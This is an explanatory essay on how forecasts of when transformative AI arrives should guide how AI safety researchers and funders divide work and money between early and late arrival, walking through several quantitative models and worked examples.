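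He adds that many forecasters known for a single date already have broad distributions. Around the start of 2026, for example, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% for all later terms. Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice.

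One objection is that good arguments should count for more than the number of people on each side. Karnofsky gave this reason in 2016 for putting little weight on surveys. He thought most respondents answered without much thought and didn't break the question into parts. An average also gives people who know the most promising approach the same weight as everyone else. He relied more on long technical discussions with three researchers, though he acknowledged that they were friends and not a representative sample.

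He was right that an unexamined guess deserves less weight than a worked-out argument. But people outside the field often cannot tell which argument is better, and Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for other signs, such as a good record on smaller predictions and a willingness to make claims that others can check. By those standards, Kokotajlo deserves more weight than most people who have never published a date, even though his scenario predicted faster progress than occurred.

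A strong argument still leaves a broad distribution. Suppose someone starts with equal weight on the forecasters who give a 10% and a 1% chance of arrival each year, then finds an argument that is four times as likely to exist if the first forecaster is right than if the second is. The weight on the first rises to 80%. The combined forecast is then 74% for arrival within twenty years, 16% for arrival in the fifty years after that, and 10% for no arrival in either period. The first forecaster alone would have given no arrival a 0.1% chance.

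## A formula for dividing work between early and late arrival

People who think transformative AI could arrive at widely different times have to decide which arrival dates to work on. Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that putting most effort into the likelier period can be a mistake. If AI arrives early, there will have been less time to make it safe, so extra work aimed at early arrival may make more difference.

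He built two models of this. Both treat the safety of AI that arrives soon (S) and the safety of AI that arrives later (L) as separate problems, and compare the value of one more unit of work on each. That value, v, is

v = p × m

where p is the probability that people will face the problem and m is the chance that the extra unit solves it. The forecasts supply p, so most of the modelling goes into m.

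### Returns on a problem of unknown difficulty

Suppose researchers will solve a problem once they have put in D years of work and not before, and nobody knows even roughly how large D is. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the probability is spread evenly over the powers of ten between the lowest plausible difficulty, x, and the highest, y. The chance of success by the time researchers have put in z years is then

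ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If D lies somewhere between 1 and 10,000 years of work, every tenfold increase in work adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and every doubling adds about 7.5. One extra year of work makes the difference with probability

1 / (z × ln(y/x))

This is 0.11% if the total is 100 years and 0.011% if it is 1,000. The value of extra work is therefore inversely proportional to the total. A Pareto distribution, the continuous form of Laplace's rule, also gives a chance proportional to 1/z for each extra unit.

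The width of the range matters much less than the total. If D could span six powers of ten for one problem and three for the other, m would change by only a factor of two. Cotton-Barratt therefore leaves the width out of his simple models.

### The direct-work model

One model assumes that present work has no effect on how much work other people do. Let r be all the relevant work a problem will have received by the time AI arrives, and let n measure how well present work is aimed, compared with work done just before arrival. Then m is proportional to n/r, and

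v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The input n accounts for what Ord calls nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. People who work on a distant risk may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work easy. In 2014 Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

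To illustrate r, suppose the work done each year grows by 4%. If AI arrives after 45 years, the total work done before then is about ten times as large as if it arrives after 10 years. Without growth the ratio would be 4.5, and with 10% growth it would be about 45.

Cotton-Barratt used the median of his colleagues' eight estimates for the soon-to-later ratio. For each of the other inputs, he had five estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, who made them without discussion.

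| Input | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Soon-to-later ratio, p(S)/p(L) | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Aim of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by arrival, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The last input, h, belongs to the other model. The medians of the first three multiply to 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work on early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as one on later AI, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

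This does not mean that everyone should work on early AI. As people move to it, r(S) grows and the advantage shrinks. The two kinds of work are equally valuable when

r(S)/r(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L)

With the 2015 medians, the right-hand side is 0.33, so early AI should receive a third as much total work as later AI. The researchers expected it to receive a tenth as much.

### The field-growth model

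The other model makes the opposite assumption, that present work attracts more work. Work on each problem grows exponentially until AI arrives, so anyone who raises today's total by 1% also raises the total at every later date by 1%. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success to a small total as to a large one, and the arrival date drops out of the calculation. What remains is how much one unit adds, in percentage terms, to the work done so far, h:

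v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

One unit adds 1% to a problem that has received 100 units and a third of a percent to one that has received 300.

Ord suggested that an hour spent early on recruiting people to a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later, whereas money in the stock market might pay for twice as much labour after two or three decades. He expected recruitment to level off once the people who were easiest to reach had joined.

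The 2015 medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so in this model work on later AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. The two are equally valuable when past work is divided in proportion to the probabilities. Early AI was only 22% as likely as later AI but had received a third as much work.

Cotton-Barratt deliberately made the models err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. He concluded that neither kind of work was worth several orders of magnitude more than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other. Work on later AI was useful mainly because it attracted people and attention, and he thought its organisers should plan it with that in mind. He also took the results as weak evidence that more people should work on early AI.

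He also had a psychological reason for that last conclusion. If early arrival has a 1% chance, a person who spends twenty years preparing for it will look foolish in most of the other 99% of cases. He suspected that this puts people off, although he also saw an argument that people are drawn to risks that feel close.

### Break-even ratios

Each model has a break-even soon-to-later ratio, at which the two kinds of work have equal value. In the direct-work model, the other two medians multiply to 15, so the break-even ratio is 1/15, or about 0.07. In the field-growth model, it is 1/3, or about 0.33. The models give different answers about which work is worth more only when the ratio is between 0.07 and 0.33, and the 2015 median of 0.22 fell in that range.

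| Soon-to-later ratio | Value of soon work relative to later work: direct-work model | Field-growth model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | About 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.22 (2015 median) | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 (the floor for a yearly chance that never rises) | 6 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 (close to the Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 (Ord in 2026) | 38 | 7.5 |

Since 0.22 is below the floor of 0.4, a researcher who gave that answer must have expected the yearly chance of arrival to rise. For example, if the researcher gave AI an 80% chance of arriving within the seventy years, 14% would fall in the first twenty years and 66% in the next fifty. The average yearly chance would then rise from 0.8% in the first period to 2.9% in the second.

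That view was defensible in 2015, but the field-growth result depends on it. Anyone who accepts the other medians but expects the yearly chance to stay level or fall should find soon work more valuable in both models, because 0.4 is above both break-even ratios.

With a present-day ratio of 0.7, both models favour soon work, by factors of 10.5 and 2.1. But the estimates behind the medians differ a lot. Combining every estimate of n with every estimate of r gives 25 versions of the direct-work model, and the five estimates of h give five versions of the field-growth model.

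| Versions in which soon work is worth more | Ratio of 0.22 | Ratio of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-work model | 19 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Field-growth model | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The higher ratio changes the result mainly in the field-growth model. There are few estimates, all from colleagues at one institute, so these counts are weak evidence for or against either result.

### Inputs that have changed since 2015

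Replacing 0.22 with 0.7 updates only one of the inputs. The others are also more than ten years old, and the amount of past work has changed. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, two organisations did almost all AI safety work in 2014 and together spent $1.75 million. Spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. When a field doubles every year, each year's work is about as large as everything before it, so the 2015 estimates of h would have gone out of date quickly.

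The model uses only the ratio of work on the two problems, so growth in the field matters only if new work was divided differently from old work, as it may have been. Suppose that by 2015 later AI had received three units of work and early AI one, and that the total has since grown twentyfold, with people splitting the new work evenly. The totals are now 41 and 39, and h(L)/h(S) has fallen from 3 to about 1.05. With a soon-to-later ratio of 0.7, the field-growth model then gives 0.74, so later work is worth more again. With the same 0.7 ratio, soon work is worth more only if later AI has received at least 1.4 times as much past work as early AI has.

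There is little evidence on whether effort has already moved towards preparing for early arrival, which is probably the most useful thing to find out for this model. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history that counts notable events in each line of research, lists only one recent event, in 2024, for agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. Slow theoretical work like this suits late arrival, so its decline suggests that effort has moved towards early arrival. But value learning, which tries to get machines to learn what people want, had also gone quiet by 2021, and Cotton-Barratt had given work on much the same problem as an example of preparing for early arrival. Papers on both subjects continue to appear, and a count of events does not measure the volume of work. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests analysing how the safety community now divides its effort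 between arrival dates.

Work today is probably better aimed at early AI than work in 2015 was. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, warned that researchers might spend years making deep neural networks safe, only for AGI to run on something entirely different. The leading systems of 2026 are still deep neural networks. AI that arrives soon will probably resemble systems researchers can already test, whereas AI in the 2070s might not. Raising n(S)/n(L) from 1.5 to 3, the highest of the 2015 estimates, would double the direct-work result to 21.

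The 2016 project that Kumar describes was meant to make such inputs more reliable. The Future of Life Institute recommended $119,670 for it. Kumar reports a plan to estimate nearsightedness from how people in the past had proposed to deal with other challenges they saw coming, which would be better evidence than five people's guesses.

The change in r is harder to judge. The field has grown fast, and if growth continues for decades, later AI will have received far more than ten times as much work as early AI. AI systems may also do much of the research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts that people will have more opportunity to use AI labour if AI arrives later. Both effects would raise r(L)/r(S), and so the value of direct work on early AI.

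### If returns are not logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt warns that both models depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. His argument from unknown difficulty concerns a single problem, but AI safety contains many. In a separate essay, he shows that returns can also be logarithmic across a whole field. If the problems range in difficulty over several powers of ten, and harder ones are no more valuable, researchers who solve the easiest first will gain about the same benefit from each doubling of work.

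Some real fields fit this pattern. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while research spending has grown exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict, though there may be other reasons. The pattern should fail at the beginning and end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. It is unclear how well the number of leading contributors measures progress.

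AI safety was a very new field in 2015, so square-root returns are worth trying. The value of an extra unit then falls with the square root of r, so a tenfold difference in total work changes that value by a factor of only 3.2. In the field-growth model, the arrival date now affects the result, because a 1% increase is worth more when the total is larger. This favours later work by the same factor of 3.2.

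| Value of soon work relative to later work | Ratio of 0.22 | Ratio of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-work model, logarithmic returns | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Direct-work model, square-root returns | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Field-growth model, logarithmic returns | 0.66 | 2.1 |
| Field-growth model, square-root returns | 0.21 | 0.66 |

Square-root returns would have removed the whole advantage of direct work on early AI in 2015. With a ratio of 0.7, that advantage remains, but later work is worth more in the field-growth model.

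Returns could also start low and then increase. Perhaps any solution requires a long stretch of predictable work, such as 1,000 years of careful testing, as well as a breakthrough of unknown difficulty. If researchers can't finish the testing before an early arrival, extra work to prepare for one achieves almost nothing. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) use an S-shaped curve, in which the chance of success rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. They ask when a funder who expects AI soon should still save money for a late arrival. In their model, saving is worthwhile only occasionally. Success has to be unlikely now but within reach after a few decades of preparation, the funder must discount the future very little, and influence over AI developers must either stay affordable or not matter much.

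### Overlap and uncertain totals

Both models treat the two problems as separate, although much of the work helps with both. A person who trains as a safety researcher to prepare for AI in the 2030s can still work in the 2050s. Suppose each unit of work on either problem counts as half a unit on the other. If v(S)/v(L) is A without overlap, it becomes

(A + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 × A)

The 2015 results then change from 3.3 to 1.4 in the direct-work model and from 0.66 to 0.87 in the field-growth model. Which problem people choose matters less as the problems overlap more.

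One-way overlap can reverse the answer. If work aimed at early AI is a third as useful for later AI as work designed for later AI, and work aimed at later AI does nothing for early AI, the field-growth result rises from 0.66 to about 1. Cotton-Barratt said he did not know which way assuming independence pushed his results. Forethought notes that direct work on early arrival builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI comes later, so at least some work aimed at early AI also helps with later AI.

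Nobody knows how much work each problem will receive. The value of an extra unit depends on 1/r, so the formula should use the average of 1/r, not the average of r. Suppose early AI will receive 10 units for certain, while later AI is equally likely to receive 20 or 380. The average of 1/20 and 1/380 is 1/38, so the correct value of r(L)/r(S) is 3.8. Using the average of 200 units would give 20. The correct value is much lower because most of the value of work on later AI comes from the case in which it receives only 20 units. With a soon-to-later ratio of 0.7 and an n ratio of 1.5, the result falls from 21 to 4.

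Uncertainty about early AI has the opposite effect. If it is equally likely to receive 2 units or 18, the average is still 10, but the average of 1/r is about 1/3.6, which raises the result from 4 to 11. The 2-unit case might be arrival in 2028, before most of the work is done.

Averaging the final ratios also gives the wrong answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that soon work is worth 4 and later work 1, and a 50% chance of the reverse. Each is then worth 2.5 on average. But the average of 4/1 and 1/4 is about 2.1, which makes soon work look twice as valuable, and dividing later work by soon work instead would make later work look twice as valuable. Cotton-Barratt therefore advises estimating the expected value of each kind of work before dividing.

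### The probability of no arrival

Neither formula includes the probability that transformative AI doesn't arrive in either period. If that probability rises and the probabilities of early and late arrival fall by the same proportion, their ratio stays the same, and so does the best division of work between the two periods.

The chance of no arrival matters a great deal when people compare work on AI with work on something else. Davidson's central prior gives 6% for the soon period, 10% for the later period and 84% for no arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give 33%, 45% and 22%. The soon-to-later ratios are 0.66 (calculated before rounding the percentages) and 0.73, so the two forecasts lead to almost the same division of AI work. But AI work for either period is about five times as valuable under the experts' forecast.

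Suppose that under the experts' forecast, a unit of soon work does twice as much good as the best available work on pandemics. Under Davidson's prior it does only about a third as much, and the funder should choose pandemics. The chance that the safety problem is solvable at all also multiplies the value of all AI work. It cancels when people compare soon work with later work, unless they think the problem is more likely to be solvable in one case than in the other.

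This cancelling depends on the assumption that present work does nothing for AI that arrives after 2096. Cotton-Barratt thought such work probably mattered less. That makes sense in the direct-work model, because the problem would have received an enormous amount of work by then. But in the field-growth model the arrival date makes no difference, so work on later AI should count in full even if AI arrives in 2120.

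If all of the experts' 22% for no arrival stands for arrival after 2096, counting it as later arrival lowers their field-growth result from 2.2 to 1.5. Under Davidson's prior, where roughly 12 of the 84 points are for AGI being impossible, the result falls from 2 to about 0.2, which makes work for later arrival worth about five times as much as work for early arrival. That conclusion requires a field to keep growing exponentially for more than seventy years, which at 10% a year would make it about 800 times its present size by 2096.

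## Where extra work achieves most

Cotton-Barratt's formula multiplies the probability of early or late arrival by how much good an extra unit of work would do in that case, which AI safety researchers call leverage. The more likely dates are therefore not always the best ones to prepare for.

Cotton-Barratt estimated leverage mostly from how much work each problem would receive. People now argue about other influences on leverage, such as how good the future would be if the work succeeded.

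### Ord's advice from 2014

In 2014, Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on risks to humanity's survival. One reason to wait is that it is harder to foresee what work will be useful when a risk is further away. One reason to start early is growth, since early recruits have time to recruit others. Ord gave three more reasons to start early. A movement that is training specialists for the wrong risk wastes less effort if someone corrects its course in the first year than in the tenth. People benefit for longer from a skill or an efficient organisation if they acquire it sooner. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so extra people can't make up for a late start. He was least sure about this last reason, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

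Ord thought that work on growth or on choosing a better course might be worth ten times as much if done early. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on this work and on self-improvement, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. Poor foresight matters less for money and political influence, because people can redirect them once they know what the problem requires.

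This advice depended on a forecast. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years. For someone who still believes the 2040 date, only 14 years remain, and by Ord's reasoning they should now do more of the specific research.

Readers objected at the time that doing good research is itself a way to recruit, since people who only talk about research attract others who like to talk about it. Ord had partly allowed for this by accepting early research that helped a field grow or choose its course. The Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again in January 2026 and asked whether the community should have put more into growth and less into research over the past decade. Readers who explained their answers leaned towards growth, but there were too few of them to settle the question.

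### Automated AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045

In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compare three dates for the full automation of AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. All three fall in the soon period, which Cotton-Barratt's split treats as a single case. The dispute about early and late work has moved inside the first twenty years, and arrival after 2046 hardly appears in it. (Transformative AI might follow automated research by some years, so the 2045 case could still end in the later period.)

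They separate two ways of doing good. Let P be the chance that AI does not take over from humanity, and F the expected value of the future if it doesn't. Counting a takeover as worth nothing, the future is worth P × F. Work against takeover raises P, so it adds

(increase in P) × F

and work on other problems, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, adds

P × (increase in F)

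Extra work on one problem therefore achieves more when other people handle the other problems well. For example, preventing an AI takeover achieves little if a dictator then rules forever, and a plan for sharing power is useless if AI has already taken over.

Taylor and MacAskill each compared F across the three dates by estimating four probabilities and multiplying them. Each estimate assumes that AI has not taken over and that the earlier steps went well. Taylor's estimate comes first in each cell.

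| Condition for a very good future | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
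| Published product | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case on Taylor's estimates, and 54% more on MacAskill's. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. This comparison leaves out how likely each case is. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, so 2035 beats 2045 by about 75% on her estimates, not the published 93%.)

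Taylor and MacAskill give extreme concentration of power as the main reason 2027 scores worse than 2035, but that row of their table accounts for a gain of only 5% or 8%. The rows on values and reflection together account for 25% or 47%, and they are the least certain. Taylor describes her numbers there as guesses that she cannot fully explain, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. Part of the mismatch arises because the row on values also covers less extreme concentration, such as power held by a hundred people.

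The score for 2045 is low mostly because of expectations about China. Both think China is more likely to lead by then, and both put the chance of extreme concentration of power at around 50% if it gains a decisive lead. A reader who disagrees with either point could easily get a different order.

They first expected the future to look better if transformative AI arrived later, but the exercise changed their minds. They now think that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could rank 2027 first. They think the general point that F varies with the arrival date matters more than the numbers.

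The comparison also depends on how far extra work can lower the risk, which they do not estimate. If transformative AI arrives later, resources have longer to grow. At the 10–25% a year they give for the effective altruism community's past growth, resources would be 2.1 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to respond, and the risk is probably lower with later arrival, so less of it would be left to remove.

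Taylor and MacAskill think the best arrival dates to focus on depend on the type of work. Researchers and policy specialists who can start at once should probably focus on early dates, when skilled people are scarcer than money. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and later arrival leaves more time to pay for AI labour. People who work on improving the future should tentatively focus on 2045, because a takeover is less likely with later arrival, so their work is more likely to matter. Taylor and MacAskill are unsure whether such work could achieve more by then, since the safety community may have lost its present influence over the leading companies.

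The advice to researchers is harder to follow at the end of 2026 than it was in January. Work aimed at the possibility that transformative AI arrives in 2027 now has about a year to succeed, which rules out most projects that require hiring or training anyone. Extra work may achieve more as transformative AI gets closer and help gets scarcer, but it must achieve less once there is too little time to finish anything.

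### Projects that take five years or more

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that people already working on AI risk undervalue slow projects. He thinks governments and universities should do much more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but he also thinks the specialists have already shifted a long way towards preparing for this and may be betting on it.

His example in the Forethought essay is a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish, and then to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. If the book would be worthless in that case, its expected value falls by 20%. A loss of that size seldom changes a decision, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one.

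The loss is larger if a book keeps doing good for years after it comes out. A one in five chance over five years is about 4.4% a year. If that yearly chance stays the same and the benefit is spread evenly over the ten years after the book starts to have an effect, the book keeps about 65% of its value.

The value of a project also depends on the forecast. Ord quotes a distribution from Kokotajlo with a median of 2030, under which a five-year project begun in early 2026 would lose more than half its value.

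Ord draws his evidence from his own career. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, but he now considers the book one of the best things he has done. These examples show that slow projects can achieve an enormous amount. However, he picked them after they had succeeded, so they cannot show how often such projects succeed.

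Ord doesn't claim that slow projects are usually the best choice. AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favors direct work today, sometimes more strongly than the risk that a slow project will finish too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives early. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Ord's median arrival date was still 2038 in August 2026, and Ord wanted governments to hedge against early arrival while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

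Planning for later arrival also changes which projects look good. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, other companies may lead the industry, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have made AI a major political issue. Ord therefore favours plans that do not depend on who is in charge today. He also advises against statements that would discredit the people who made them if ten years passed without transformative AI.

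A reader on LessWrong agreed with much of this but replied that most people should still focus on early arrival because extra work achieves more there. The reader's reasons are that people can aim work more precisely at a world that resembles the present, that early arrival is more dangerous, and that people reason better about concrete, nearby events. The reader also expects work for early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, more so than work for late arrival would if AI comes early.

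Part of this disagreement is about dates. The reader gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, so a book that takes five years to write would keep half its value instead of 80%. The claim about transfer matters even to someone who shares Ord's forecast. It seems plausible for training researchers or testing current models, but less so for anything built around particular companies or officials. Another reader pointed out a possible harm, which is that AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing ahead themselves.

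Unfinished work may also keep some value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems capable of research could take up an incomplete research programme once they exist. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The argument applies more to theoretical research than to books or careers in government, and it assumes that people can trust the AI with the research.

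### How fast to spend a fixed budget

A funder has to choose between spending now, in case AI arrives early, and investing the money to spend more later. Cook and Corlouer model this choice. In a simple version of their model, the funder has money M, which grows at rate r, and spends x a year on research. The stock of research is R, and

- dM/dt = r × M − x
- dR/dt = x^η
- U = ∫ p(t) × Q(R(t)) dt

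p(t) is the probability density of AI arriving at time t, and Q is the chance that it goes well given the research done by then. U is therefore the overall chance of success, and a computer searches for the spending plan that maximizes U.

The exponent η sets how quickly returns diminish within a year. The paper's value of 0.3 means that doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. Spending $100 million in each of two years therefore produces about 1.6 times as much as spending $200 million in one. Diminishing returns favour spreading the money out, investment growth favours waiting, and a high chance that transformative AI arrives early favours spending soon.

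The full model adds spending on influence over AI developers. This influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years and gets more expensive as others compete for it. The model also discounts the future by 2% a year to account for other disasters. It has around forty inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

The best average spending rates for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's capital each year, were roughly:

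| Chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The earlier AI arrives, the faster funders should spend, however hard the problem is. A harder problem means they should spend faster if AI comes early but more slowly if it comes late. This is probably because Q is S-shaped, so a funder with little time has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with decades can save up first.

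Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their money a year and concluded that they should spend at least 5%. The best spending plan gave 39% more utility than spending a constant 4% a year if the problem was of medium difficulty and the median arrival date was 2030, but less than 2% more if the problem was hard and the median was 2050.

The high rates in the table come from using a single guess for each input. When Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results are more useful because no funder knows the inputs, and they are much closer to what funders were already doing.

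Funding has also changed since the model was published. The model assumed $4 billion for AI risk, growing at first by 20% a year. That sum came from an estimate of about $32 billion for all of effective altruism, which included Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune. His company FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. Halving the starting money lowers the model's utility by about 31%, and slower growth lowers the best spending rate. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it poorly represents research funded by others, which matters most if AI comes late.

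For teams that choose between building their abilities and using them up on urgent work, the best plan in a second version of the model puts the greatest effort only after the most likely arrival year. This is less odd than it sounds, because most of the probability can lie after that year. Kokotajlo, for example, thought 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. In a comment on the forum version of Cook and Corlouer, a reader had asked whether the result was odd enough to refute the model.

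*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a model in which money left over after AGI arrives has value. Earlier arrival still calls for faster spending in this model, so the result does not depend on assuming that leftover money is worthless.

Funders can use such models without a very precise forecast. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares two forecasts, one with a 2027 median and one with a 2039 median. A funder who was almost certain of the later forecast would gain 40% in utility by switching to the earlier one and changing plans to match. The opposite switch would gain 20%, though for a hard problem, wrongly expecting early arrival is the worse mistake. Changing the weight on either forecast by less than ten percentage points makes little or no difference.

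### A two-year project or a ten-year project

Suppose someone must choose in December 2026 between a project that ends in December 2028 and one that ends in December 2036. Each does good only if transformative AI arrives after that project ends and by 2096.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and Kokotajlo give very different forecasts. The experts' answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and a straight line gives the earlier years. Kokotajlo's chances by presidential term add up to 28% by January 2029 and 76% by January 2037. Taking out an assumed 5% for 2026 gives:

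| Forecast | 2027–2028 | 2029–2036 | 2037–2096 | No arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3% | 12% | 63% | 22% |
| Kokotajlo | 24% | 51% | 18–25% | 0–7% |

The two-year project has about the same chance of being useful under both forecasts, 75% under the experts' and 69–76% under Kokotajlo's. The ten-year project's chance falls from 63% under the experts' forecast to 18–25% under Kokotajlo's. To be as worthwhile as the two-year project, it therefore has to do 1.2 times as much good under the experts' forecast and 3 to 3.8 times as much under Kokotajlo's.

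But the ten-year project also takes five times as much work, so it should be compared with five two-year projects in a row, the later of which may also finish too late. To match them, the ten-year project would have to do as much good as 5.5 two-year projects under the experts' forecast and 9 to 10 under Kokotajlo's. The figure would be 5 if arrival dates didn't matter, so slow work loses little under the experts' forecast.

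Other assumptions about leverage change the comparison between one short project and one long one:

| Assumption | Good the long project must do, relative to the short one: experts | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Same leverage for every arrival date | 1.2 | 3.0–3.8 |
| Double leverage for arrival by 2036 | 1.4 | 5.0–6.5 |
| An unfinished long project keeps 30% of its value from 2029 | 1.1 | 1.9–2.1 |
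| The short project is useless if AI arrives after 2036 | 0.2 | 2.0–2.8 |

Under the experts' forecast, whether the short project goes out of date matters much more than doubling the leverage of early arrival. A detailed plan for current models might be useless by 2037, but a trained researcher would probably still be useful. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, the long project has to do more good in every row of the table.

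For someone who gives the two forecasts equal weight and assumes the same leverage for every date, the ten-year project has to do about 1.7 or 1.8 times as much good as the two-year project.
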